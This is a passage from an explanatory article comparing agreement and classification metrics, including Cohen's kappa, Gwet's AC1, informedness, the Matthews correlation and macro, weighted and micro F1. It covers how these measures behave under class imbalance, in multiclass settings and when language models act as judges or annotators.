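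Gwet argues that kappa and pi overestimate chance agreement when one class dominates, because skilled raters who label nearly everyone positive may be right. A simulation supports this within Gwet's model. With 95% of cases truly positive and each rater guessing on 5% of cases, kappa averaged between 32% and 39% below the value that Gwet defines as the true reliability, while AC1 was less than 1% below it. AC1 also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 in samples of 100 cases, compared with about 0.16 for kappa.

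Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that the simulation measured closeness to a true value that Gwet had defined within the framework behind AC1, so AC1 could be expected to come closest. Abar and Loken's simulations favoured informedness for the same reason.

The simulated raters are also less reliable on the rare class than one might expect from their 5% guessing rate. In 100 cases, a rater correctly labels about 4.9 of the 5 negatives but wrongly labels about 2.4 of the 95 positives as negative. About a third of the rater's negative labels are therefore wrong, so anyone who acts on those labels has reason to care about the lower figure.

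### What kappa's defenders say

Vach and Gerke argue that any reasonable measure must take the class proportions into account, because they limit how often two raters can disagree. If both raters call 90% of cases positive, they can disagree on at most 20%, so 80% agreement is the worst possible result. The two doctors each call 94 X-rays normal, so they must agree on at least 88. Their 92 is a third of the way from that minimum to perfect agreement. Artstein and Poesio cite a similar case, in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two coders who label at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed 90% is worse than chance.

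On this view, kappa is low because the doctors rarely agree about the class that is hard to find. Each calls 6 X-rays abnormal, but only 2 are the same. The proportion of specific agreement is 0.957 for "normal" and 0.333 for "abnormal". In Gwet's table of 125 people, the raters gave seven negative labels between them and never gave one to the same person. The table contains almost no evidence that either rater can recognise a negative case, and a coefficient near zero describes that fairly.

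That defence is limited because a coefficient that depends on so few cases is unstable. If the raters in Gwet's table had agreed that one person was negative, with each rater's totals unchanged, Cohen's kappa would have risen from −0.02 to 0.27, and AC1 from 0.94 to 0.96. A low kappa in a lopsided sample can therefore mean either that the raters are poor at spotting the rare class or that the sample has too few rare cases to tell. Changing the formula would not distinguish the two, but a larger sample of rare cases would help.

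Vach and Gerke object mainly to AC1's chance term, E = 2m(1 − m). This is the probability that two independent raters, each calling a share m of cases positive, will disagree, so AC1's E is 1 minus Scott's. As one class becomes more common, Scott's E rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's E can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the raters classify at random.

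Unbalanced classes therefore raise AC1 even when the raters are guessing blindly. If two raters independently call 90% of cases positive, they agree on 82% and their AC1 is 0.78. If each calls 99% positive, AC1 is 0.98. When both call 90% positive and agree as little as those rates allow, Vach and Gerke calculate an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. They accept that AC1 may have a separate use, but find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. Their objection is strong when raters may well be guessing blindly, but weaker for two experts who plainly know most of the answers, which is the case Gwet had in mind.

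For the two doctors with a kappa of 0.29, S is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91. Both are closer to the raw agreement of 0.92, but S only restates it on another scale, and AC1 nearly reproduces it whenever one class dominates. Reporting the two proportions of specific agreement beside kappa is more informative. Here they are 0.957 for normal X-rays and 0.333 for abnormal ones, so the doctors agree much less about abnormal X-rays.

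The disagreement matters in practice because many researchers translate coefficients into words. The usual scale is from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect". On this scale, the two doctors' agreement is fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. Landis and Koch proposed the scale for kappa, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary.

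*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. According to Vach and Gerke, that study applied the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, and many others copied this. Citations of Gwet's 2008 paper rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021, and a letter to a medical journal criticised a team for using kappa instead of AC1. Vach and Gerke call switching to AC1 while keeping the old verbal scale "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 as an alternative when a disease is rare, but warns that the scale does not apply to it and that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared.

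## Does invariance also protect a score when class proportions change?

Invariance does not protect a score when class proportions change, because it only covers renaming the classes in the same set of cases. Suppose a spam filter moves to an inbox with a different share of spam, and its error rates on spam and on legitimate mail stay the same. Informedness then stays the same too, but kappa, markedness and the Matthews correlation can change a great deal.

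Swapping the class labels is easy to confuse with changing the class proportions because both can move prevalence from 0.20 to 0.80. Making ordinary mail the positive class does this without changing any messages, and the filter's kappa stays at 0.474. Testing the filter on mail that is 80% spam also gives a prevalence of 0.80, but kappa is then 0.431.

### The same filter in four inboxes

Suppose the filter always catches 75% of the spam and passes 81.25% of the ordinary mail, so that only the mix changes:

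| Share of spam | Informedness | Kappa | Matthews correlation | Markedness | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5625 | 0.431 | 0.468 | 0.389 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.564 | 0.565 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.5625 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.429 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.5625 | 0.056 | 0.142 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

At 1% spam, 10,000 messages contain 100 spam messages. The filter catches 75 of them and wrongly flags about 1,856 ordinary messages, making 1,881 errors. Flagging the same number of messages at random would produce about 1,993 errors, so kappa, the share of those errors that the filter avoids, is only 0.056. Almost all the errors in both cases are false alarms, and the filter raises nearly as many as random flagging does.

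The normalisers account for the whole table. Since D equals informedness times p(1 − p), the other three formulas become

kappa = informedness × 2p(1 − p) / [p(1 − b) + b(1 − p)]

Matthews correlation = informedness × √{p(1 − p) / [b(1 − b)]}

markedness = informedness × p(1 − p) / [b(1 − b)]

As spam becomes rare, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero, but the bias b does not, because the filter still flags 18.75% of the ordinary mail. Kappa and markedness therefore fall roughly in proportion to p, and the Matthews correlation falls roughly in proportion to the square root of p. At 0.1% spam, kappa is 0.006 and the Matthews correlation is 0.045. When half the mail is spam, kappa's multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the bias, so kappa equals informedness on a balanced test set.

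Up to a constant multiple, informedness is the only score of the form D/n(p, b) that stays fixed in this way. Any such score is informedness times the multiplier p(1 − p)/n(p, b), so each classifier must keep the same multiplier at every prevalence. Two classifiers that flag the same share of the mail at some prevalence have the same p and b there, and therefore the same multiplier. The bias of an almost perfect classifier rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as prevalence rises, so it equals any other classifier's bias at some prevalence, and the two must share a multiplier. All classifiers therefore have the same multiplier at every prevalence, which makes n a constant times p(1 − p).

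All of this assumes that the filter has the same recall and specificity in every inbox. An inbox with more spam may also contain spam that is harder to detect, and then informedness changes too.

The plot of recall against the false positive rate shows the same thing. The filter is at (0.1875, 0.75) in every inbox, since neither coordinate depends on the mix. Lines of equal informedness are parallel to the diagonal, as Powers (2015) describes in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, and they don't move when the mix changes. Lines of equal kappa are also straight, but their slope changes with the mix. The one through the filter's point has a slope of 2.1 at 20% spam and 3.8 at 1%.

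A change in class proportions can reverse how kappa ranks two filters. A cautious filter that catches only 36% of the spam but never raises a false alarm has an informedness of 0.36 in any inbox, well below the original filter's 0.5625. On kappa, the original filter scores higher at 50% spam (0.56 to 0.36), the two tie at 20%, and the cautious filter scores higher at 1% (0.53 to 0.06).

Renaming the classes and changing their proportions are therefore separate tests, and a score can pass either one without the other:

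| | Same score when the classes are renamed | Different score when the classes are renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Same score at every prevalence | Informedness, balanced accuracy | Recall, specificity |
| Score changes with prevalence | Kappa, Matthews correlation, markedness, accuracy | Precision, negative predictive value, F1 |

### What "robust to class imbalance" can mean

Kappa and the Matthews correlation both have a constant baseline, meaning that a blind guesser averages 0 at any prevalence. Researchers often recommend them as robust to class imbalance, and in this sense they are right. But a good classifier's score can still change with prevalence.

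Both senses can appear in one paper. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) credits the coefficient with "a balanced measurement even in the presence of class imbalances", but also lists its dependence on prevalence as a drawback that hinders comparisons between datasets. *SoftMCC* (2026) cites recent experiments in which the Matthews correlation behaved more reliably than accuracy on skewed data. These results fit the first sense but have no bearing on the second.

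*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) proves that the Matthews correlation is not robust to class imbalance and proposes a modified version, which adds a regularising term to the variance of the predictions in the formula. When the term is zero, the score is the ordinary Matthews correlation. As the term grows, the score and the threshold that maximises it depend less on the class proportions.

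### Powers's mixtures of knowledge and guesswork

Powers tested the scores on answers whose quality he had fixed in advance. In *The Problem with Kappa*, he mixes a share of informed answers, which are always right, with guesses that say "positive" at a set rate. He varies the prevalence, the guessing rate and the informed share. A negative share describes someone who knows the truth and deliberately gives the opposite answer. The tables hold expected values, so sampling error plays no part. Some columns carry the heading 99% above results for 1%, but a fresh calculation confirms every figure below:

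| Informed share | Prevalence | Guesses saying "positive" | Bias | F1 | Informedness | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.575 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 15% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 15% | 80% | 20% | 29% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| −15% | 80% | 80% | 71% | 0.72 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.14 |

F1 does worst when class proportions change. It gives 0.72 to a system that deliberately gets 15% of its answers wrong on imbalanced data, but 0.575 to a system with some knowledge on balanced data.

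The third row, where 80% of cases are positive, matters most for kappa. The system catches 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 32% of the positives, and its false positive rate is 0.85 × 0.20 = 17%. The difference is the 15% that Powers built in. Cohen's kappa is about half that, and Fleiss kappa, which also falls when the margins differ, is negative.

From such rows Powers concludes that deploying a system where the skew is the reverse of its validation set will roughly halve Cohen's kappa, negate Fleiss kappa and leave informedness unchanged. This conclusion relies on class-exchange invariance, because the second and third rows have the same prevalence but describe different systems, which guess "positive" at different rates. Swapping the class names in the third row turns it into a system that guesses "positive" 80% of the time in a population with 20% positives. That is the second row's system moved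 to a population with the opposite skew, and swapping the names changes none of the three scores.

The rule of thumb holds only for weak classifiers, though. If half the answers are informed, the same change in class proportions lowers Cohen's kappa from 0.50 to 0.32 and Fleiss kappa from 0.50 to 0.25. For the spam filter, going from 20% to 80% spam lowers Cohen's kappa only from 0.474 to 0.431, and Fleiss kappa from 0.467 to 0.413. The filter's flags mostly depend on which messages are spam, whereas a system that mostly guesses keeps flagging at close to its old rate when the proportions change.

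Powers had also run a simulation, which he reports briefly in *Evaluation Evaluation* and more fully in *Evaluation*. He generated 110 random tables, each with four classes and 128 cases, at 11 levels of informedness. To make each table, he blended a table of perfect answers with a table of chance answers whose margins he drew at random, then added or removed cases at random to bring the total to 128. Kappa tracked informedness and the correlation fairly well, but F1 and the other averages of precision and recall tracked them poorly.

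Neither exercise compares the measures neutrally. Both define the right answer as the informed share of the mixture, as Abar and Loken's simulations do, and informedness recovers that share by construction. The four-class simulation also can't show what happens to kappa when a class is very rare, because a class with 1% of 128 cases has about one member.

### Is low precision the classifier's fault?

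Informedness can be high even when nearly every positive result is false. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) make this their central argument against informedness in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. They imagine a medical test on 100,001 people, 101 of whom are ill. The test finds 100 of the 101 and wrongly flags 5,000 healthy people. Informedness is 0.94, the Matthews correlation is 0.136, and precision is 0.02.

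They prefer the Matthews correlation because it is high only when recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high. In their formula, the correlation equals the square root of the product of those four rates, minus a second square root that is never negative. Since no rate exceeds 1, each rate is at least the square of the correlation when the correlation is positive. A Matthews correlation of 0.9 therefore means that all four rates are at least 0.81. An informedness of 0.9 guarantees that recall and specificity are at least 0.9, but it does not guarantee any minimum precision.

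The reply is that precision depends largely on the population. The spam filter's precision is 4p/(1 + 3p), so the same filter scores 0.80 when half the mail is spam and 0.04 when 1% is. Chicco and colleagues accept much of this. They call recall and specificity intrinsic to the classifier, and they note that prevalence in a medical dataset is often arbitrary because it depends on how many healthy controls the researchers recruited. A Matthews correlation from such a study therefore depends partly on the size of the control group.

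They therefore recommend informedness in three situations: when the test set's prevalence is unrepresentative, when the classifiers come from different datasets, and when the question is how close a classifier is to guessing. In their example of the second, classifier A has recall and specificity of 0.7, and its paper reports a Matthews correlation of 0.4 on balanced data. Classifier B has 0.8 for both, but its paper reports 0.3 because only 5% of its cases were positive. B would beat A on either dataset. If both papers publish recall and specificity, a reader can compare the classifiers by working out the Matthews correlation at any common prevalence, although *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) calls such comparisons between datasets impossible.

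These exceptions are common in practice, and some of the examples against informedness are weaker than they look. In one, a classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 positives and 9 of 10 negatives correctly. Informedness is 0.8 and the Matthews correlation is 0.027, and Chicco and colleagues call informedness "clearly misleading" here. But this table is close to the medical test with the classes renamed, and they describe the classifier in that test as objectively well informed. The real problem is that the table has only 10 negatives, and getting nine of them right is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 0.55 to nearly 1.

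The Matthews correlation can also overstate performance. Another of their classifiers correctly labels all 90,000 positives but only 1 of 11 negatives, which is barely better than always answering "positive". Its informedness is 0.09, but its Matthews correlation is 0.30.

They also ranked four algorithms that separated 40 colon-cancer patients from 22 healthy people. A decision tree came first on the Matthews correlation (0.447), naive Bayes on informedness (0.444) and a support vector machine on markedness (0.575). The choice of score can therefore change the winner, but the test sets had only about a dozen people, so even averages over ten runs give little help in deciding which winner is right.

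Precision still reveals something about a classifier, and the reply about the population goes too far if it implies otherwise. In the same 1% inbox, the cautious filter has a precision of 1 and the original filter 0.04. The original catches 39 more spam messages per 10,000 but raises 1,856 more false alarms, or about 48 for each extra spam message caught. Informedness still favors the original because, at 1% prevalence, it counts one missed spam message as heavily as 99 false alarms. Most people who use email would not accept that trade. The dispute is therefore partly about how bad each kind of error is, which can't be determined from the four counts these scores use. Informedness and its two components, recall and specificity, do carry over to populations with a different prevalence. Recall and specificity together determine the precision at any prevalence, whereas a Matthews correlation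 alone doesn't determine it at any prevalence.

### Language models as judges and annotators

Researchers who use language models to grade answers or label text check the models against a "golden set" of trusted labels. Bad behaviour is usually rare in such a set, so its prevalence matters a good deal.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Stephane Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compare two judges on 1,000 cases, of which 8.3% are violations. Their counts also yield the kappas and Matthews correlations below, which they do not report:

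| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| Informedness | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Kappa is higher for judge B. On a golden set with equal numbers of violations and safe answers, kappa would equal informedness and be higher for judge A, even though neither judge had changed.

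Collot and colleagues favour judge A because they want to know which of several models misbehaves most often. If a model's true violation rate is x, its measured rate is recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x). The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by informedness (recall minus false positive rate). If one model violates the rules in 10% of its answers and another in 20%, the measured gap is 6.1 percentage points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B.

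That argument leaves out noise. A reported rate b, measured on n answers, has a standard error of √[b(1 − b)/n], so the power to tell two similar models apart depends on informedness divided by √[b(1 − b)]. At a given prevalence, this ratio is proportional to the Matthews correlation. The two judges are therefore almost equally useful for models that misbehave at about the rate found in the golden set. The Matthews correlation's dependence on prevalence is harmless here if the golden set has the same class proportions as the answers under test.

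The paper's simulation doesn't answer this question, because it includes neither kappa nor the Matthews correlation. In 100,000 scenarios, each with three random judges and five models, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The main text and the appendix give different sample sizes for these runs. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than chance, and few real candidates are that bad.

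Other researchers interpret a low kappa on imbalanced data in opposite ways. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because the team had deliberately skewed its validation sets and expected kappa to collapse. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models that evaluated the same material had an average kappa of 0.118, which the researchers took as a sign that high raw agreement in one category came from the imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which uses models to check replies to users with psychosis, chooses kappa over F1 because kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". Kappa alone can't show which interpretation is right, but informedness often can.

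*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy theory harms relationships, reports enough figures to test this. A GPT-based annotator marked emotions in 100 posts. For sadness, it agreed with one human rater on 90 posts and had an F1 of 0.946, but kappa was only 0.260. The researchers attributed the low kappa to the prevalence paradox and considered accuracy and F1 better guides to the annotator's usefulness.

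Their figures fit only one table, in which the human marked 88 posts as sad and the annotator marked those 88 and 10 more. The annotator therefore recognised just 2 of the 12 posts that the human did not find sad. Informedness is 1 + 2/12 − 1 = 0.17, which is lower than kappa, and the lopsided mix can't explain this low value because informedness doesn't depend on class proportions. An annotator that called every post sad would have had an F1 of 0.936. Twelve posts are too few to measure specificity well, but they give no reason to think that the annotator was good despite its low kappa.

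Raw agreement is similarly misleading in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). Three experts who checked annotations from a language-model pipeline agreed with one another on 92.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.067, and with the pipeline on 95.7%. The researchers concluded that the pipeline's quality was comparable to the experts' or slightly better. But the experts' agreement and kappa imply that they marked only about 4% of the items as wrong, so a program that never found an error would agree with them about 96% of the time.

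Comparing kappas between studies is riskier still. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists ten studies with kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. A judge with recall and specificity of 0.90 has a kappa of 0.80 on a balanced sample and 0.59 on a sample with 10% positives, so differences in class proportions alone could produce most of that range.

When the judge chooses between two answers, researchers can control the class proportions through the order of the answers. RewardBench originally listed the correct answer first in every pair, so even a perfect judge would have had no meaningful kappa. Norman and colleagues predicted kappas of at most 0.05 for that reason, and they randomised the order of each pair. Their 21 judges then had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898. Randomising puts the correct answer first in about half the pairs, so kappa is nearly equal to informedness.

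Class proportions are harder to control when positives and negatives are real events. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) uses balanced accuracy because 20 of the 26 records in each test set contain a violation. A judge that always reports a violation scores 0.50 on this measure, compared with 0.77 on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for the imbalance, but specificity is still computed from only six clean records, so changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by 0.083.

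## What becomes of the invariance with more than two classes?

Suppose a mail program sorts messages into personal mail, promotions and spam. These folders can be numbered as classes 1, 2 and 3 in six different orders. The choice of order is arbitrary, so a score shouldn't depend on it. With two classes there are only two orders, and exchanging the positive and negative classes switches between them.

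Here are the program's results on 100 messages. The rows now hold the truth and the columns the predictions, unlike in the earlier tables.

| | Labelled personal | Labelled promotion | Labelled spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly personal | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Truly promotion | 4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Truly spam | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 36 | N = 100 |

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, call a score class-symmetric if its value never changes when the classes are reordered in the same way for rows and columns. For example, listing spam first moves the 25 from the bottom right corner to the top left, and spam's totals of 30 and 36 move with it. Gösgens and colleagues observe that all known multiclass measures have this property.

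### Sums over classes

For class i, let pᵢ be the share of messages that truly belong to it, bᵢ the share that the program labels with it, and tᵢ the share for which both are true. With K classes, the usual formulas are

accuracy = Σ tᵢ, with chance level E = Σ pᵢbᵢ

kappa = (accuracy − E) / (1 − E)

Matthews correlation = (accuracy − E) / √[(1 − Σ pᵢ²)(1 − Σ bᵢ²)]

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ tᵢ/pᵢ

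Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the classes' recalls. A blind guesser that picks class i with probability bᵢ has an expected recall of bᵢ for that class. The bᵢ add up to 1, so the chance level with K classes is 1/K, whatever the guesser's probabilities are.

In the example, accuracy is 0.75 and E is 0.40 × 0.36 + 0.30 × 0.28 + 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.336. Kappa is therefore 0.414/0.664 = 0.623. The Matthews correlation is 0.414/√(0.66 × 0.6624) = 0.626. The three recalls are 0.75, 0.667 and 0.833, so balanced accuracy happens to be 0.75 too. Rescaling it to correct for chance gives (0.75 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.625.

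Each formula is built from sums over the classes, and each term in a sum uses only one class's pᵢ, bᵢ and tᵢ. Reordering the classes doesn't change these sums, so all three scores are class-symmetric.

The numerator that kappa and the Matthews correlation share is also the sum of each class's excess over chance, Dᵢ = tᵢ − pᵢbᵢ. Here the excesses are 0.156 for personal mail, 0.116 for promotions and 0.142 for spam, which add up to 0.414. The excesses are always equal with two classes, but they can differ with three because four cells of the table remain free once the margins are known. The program can therefore be good at spotting spam and poor at spotting promotions.

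Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same Matthews formula by adding the classes' covariances and variances before dividing, in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*. They note that it matches a coefficient Gorodkin had already proposed. Averaging the three classes' separate Matthews correlations gives 0.624 instead of 0.626.

The invariance holds only if the classes are renamed the same way in the rows and the columns. If the program's output swaps the names "personal" and "promotion" while the answer key does not, only 34 messages count as correct and kappa falls to 0.018. Powers points out that Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated, does not depend on how the predicted labels are matched to the classes, so it is 0.625 both before and after the swap. That suits clustering, where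 the group numbers are arbitrary, but not sorting messages, where swapped labels put them in the wrong folders.

With two classes, a Matthews correlation of −1 means that swapping the classifier's labels would make it perfect. There is no single reversal with more classes, and the lowest possible score depends on the margins. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) identifies this lower limit as the coefficient's weakness. With K equally common classes and equally common labels, a classifier that is always wrong scores −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.111 for ten. A score near zero is often reasonable with ten classes, since ruling out one answer leaves nine others, but not always. Prati (2026), in *aggmetrics*, describes a ten-class classifier that always names the class after the right one. It scores −0.111, but renaming its labels would make it perfect.

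### Bets and exam marks

Informedness for two classes is the average profit of a bettor at fair odds, and there are at least two ways to extend this idea to more classes. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) keeps the stake at one coin per message, and a correct bet on class i returns 1/pᵢ coins. The average profit is then K × balanced accuracy − 1, or 1.25 coins for the mail program. A perfect bettor earns K − 1 = 2 coins, and dividing 1.25 by 2 gives the rescaled balanced accuracy, 0.625. With two classes a perfect bettor earns 1 coin, so no division is needed.

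Powers uses different payoffs, in which a correct bet on class i wins bᵢ/pᵢ and a wrong one loses bᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). A blind bet on class i is right with probability pᵢ, so its average winnings and average losses are both bᵢ, for a net of zero. A perfect classifier has bᵢ = pᵢ, so it wins exactly 1 on every bet.

| Label | Bets | Right | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
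| Personal | 36 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +23.4 |
| Promotion | 28 | 20 | 0.933 | 0.40 | +15.5 |
| Spam | 36 | 25 | 1.20 | 0.514 | +24.3 |
| All | 100 | 75 | | | +63.2 |

The program's multiclass informedness is therefore 0.632. Treating each class in turn as positive and the rest as negative gives informedness values of 0.65, 0.552 and 0.676, and their average weighted by the bias bᵢ is also 0.632. Powers's shortened formula has the prevalence pᵢ as the weight, which would give 0.629, but the weight that follows from his payoffs is the bias. This matches his later paper on kappa, where he writes that informedness "requires averaging over predicted labels". The slip makes no difference with two classes, because both classes then have the same informedness.

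Powers compares his measure to the marking of multiple-choice exams. On a question with k + 1 choices, a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses 1/k, so someone who guesses blindly gets 1/(k + 1) − [k/(k + 1)] × (1/k) = 0 on average. His measure uses these marks when every class makes up 1/(k + 1) of both the truth and the predictions. With three folders, a mistake loses half a mark, and the program earns 75 − 12.5 = 62.5 marks out of 100.

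Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer on a four-choice exam works because examiners spread the right answers evenly over the choices. If "C" were right on 60% of questions, a candidate who always answered "C" would score 0.6 − 0.4/3 = 0.47 without reading the questions. Powers's payoffs would give that candidate 0. The exam formula is Bennett's S for K classes, (K × accuracy − 1)/(K − 1), so S also gives a positive score for always choosing the most common class when the classes are uneven.

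Class symmetry, like invariance under the exchange of two classes, doesn't guarantee that a score stays the same when class proportions change. If the program keeps its error rates for each true class, but 90% of the mail is now personal and the rest is divided equally among the other classes, kappa drops from 0.623 to 0.320 and the Matthews correlation from 0.626 to 0.395. Rescaled balanced accuracy stays at 0.625 because it depends only on the recalls. Powers's informedness was fixed with two classes, but here it rises slightly, from 0.632 to 0.643, because the "everything else" in each comparison is a mixture of classes whose proportions have changed. Opitz shows that kappa equals rescaled balanced accuracy if the table is first reweighted so that all classes are equally common.

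### One class against the rest

Precision, recall and F1 require a positive class. To use them with K classes, researchers treat each class in turn as positive and the rest as negative, which produces K two-class tables. Macro averaging takes the unweighted mean of the tables' scores. Weighted averaging weights each score by the class's true size. Micro averaging adds the tables cell by cell and computes the score from the combined table.

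This is a second route to class symmetry, and it works even for a score as lopsided as F1, because reordering the classes only reorders the tables. It doesn't remove chance. The original two-class spam filter shows the difference:

| | F1, spam | F1, ordinary mail | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 0.60 | 0.867 | 0.733 | 0.813 | 0.80 |
| 30 blind flags | 0.24 | 0.747 | 0.493 | 0.645 | 0.62 |
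| Flag nothing | 0 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.711 | 0.80 |

All three averages are the same whichever class comes first, but a guesser that flags as often as the filter does still gets a macro F1 of 0.493. The guesser's score also depends on how often it flags, and falls to 0.167 if it flags everything. Opitz shows that a guesser's macro F1 is at most 1/K for K classes. Its expected F1 for class i is 2pᵢbᵢ/(pᵢ + bᵢ), the harmonic mean of pᵢ and bᵢ, which can't exceed their ordinary average. Those averages add up to 1 over the classes, which gives the bound. The macro F1 equals 1/K only if the guesser uses every label as often as the class occurs.

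Subtracting chance from macro F1 and rescaling gives kappa with two classes but not with three. With three, each class has a different excess over chance, and macro F1 divides each excess by that class's pᵢ + bᵢ before averaging. For the mail program, macro F1 is 0.746 and its chance level is 0.332, so the corrected value is 0.619, while kappa is 0.623.

The term "macro F1" also has two meanings. Some researchers use the mean of the per-class F1 scores, which is 0.733 for the spam filter, and others use the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, which is 0.746. Opitz reports that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5, and that one team in a language-processing competition tuned its system to a different version from the one the organisers used. Of 42 papers describing such competitions, only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure.

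Micro averaging comes closest to ignoring the classes. When each case has one true label and one predicted label, every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The pooled table therefore has as many false positives as false negatives, and micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 all equal accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example in which all three measures are 80.0%. Macro recall is lower, at 74.4%, because the lowest class recall is only 50.0%.

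The pooled table also contains true negatives that come from wrong answers. In a ten-class problem, a wrong answer still counts as a true negative for eight classes, so Prati's classifier, which is always wrong, has a pooled accuracy of 0.80 if all ten tables are counted. Pooling also affects the Matthews correlation, and Tamura and colleagues show that its micro average equals Bennett's S. The spam filter's Matthews correlation is 0.491 for either class, but pooling the two tables gives 0.60, which is higher than both.

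Gösgens and colleagues worked out which properties of a two-class score survive each kind of averaging:

| Property of the two-class score | Macro | Weighted | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a perfect classifier gets the top score | kept | kept | kept |
| Same score if truth and prediction change places | kept | lost | kept |
| Same average for every blind guesser | kept | kept | lost |
| Every classifier that is always wrong gets the same lowest score | lost | lost | lost |

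Weighted averaging fails the second test because its weights come only from the true labels. If the filter's predictions became the true labels, the weights would change from 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.30 and 0.70, and weighted F1 would fall from 0.813 to 0.787. The third row helps only if the two-class score already has a constant baseline. The Matthews correlation keeps its baseline of 0 under macro averaging, but F1 still has no constant baseline.

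### Powers's objection to averaging precision

Powers argues that most macro averages use the wrong units. Recall is a share of the members of a class, so it makes sense to weight it by the size of the class. Precision is a share of the predictions with a given label, so it makes sense to weight it by the number of those predictions. Both weighted averages equal accuracy, as they did for the spam filter. Powers objects to weighting precision by class size, a practice he attributes to the WEKA software package. He calls this macro averaging, though it is weighted averaging in the terms used here. For the filter, this average is 0.843, which is not the share of any group of messages.

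Prati and Johari (2026) state the general rule in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. If a score is a ratio of two weighted sums of the four counts, its micro average equals the average of the class scores weighted by their denominators. F1 is such a ratio. Its denominators for the filter are 50 and 150, so its micro average is (50 × 0.60 + 150 × 0.867)/200 = 0.80. The Matthews correlation isn't a ratio of this kind, so its pooled value can fall outside the range of the class values.

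Powers also says that macro averaging should never be done except for recall and markedness, where he considers it equivalent to micro averaging. He is right about recall, but the claim fails for markedness if one pools the one-against-the-rest tables. The filter's markedness is 0.429 for both classes, so every weighted average is 0.429, but the pooled table gives 0.60.

His objection is strong against weighting precision by class size and weaker against the plain mean. Opitz gives the plain mean, or macro precision, a clear interpretation. It is the probability that a label is correct when we choose one of the labels at random and then choose a random message with that label. For the filter it is 0.714. Someone who opens both folders equally often might want to know this probability, even though the folder of flagged mail holds only 30 of the 100 messages. Opitz cautions that the number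 depends on the class proportions, so it may not hold for another person's mail.

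## Which properties should a fair measure have, and can it have them all?

Class-exchange invariance alone is a weak requirement. Accuracy meets it, and so does a kappa-like coefficient with an arbitrary chance term of 0.10. A good score presumably needs other properties too. Gösgens and colleagues formally defined a list of such properties, checked the common scores against it, and proved that no two-class score can have them all.

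Much of the list comes from an earlier paper on clustering, *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova, 2019). Comparing two clusterings reduces to the same four counts if each pair of items is a case, which a clustering labels positive when it puts both items in the same cluster.

### The definitions

Let M(TP, FP, FN, TN) be a score for which higher is better.

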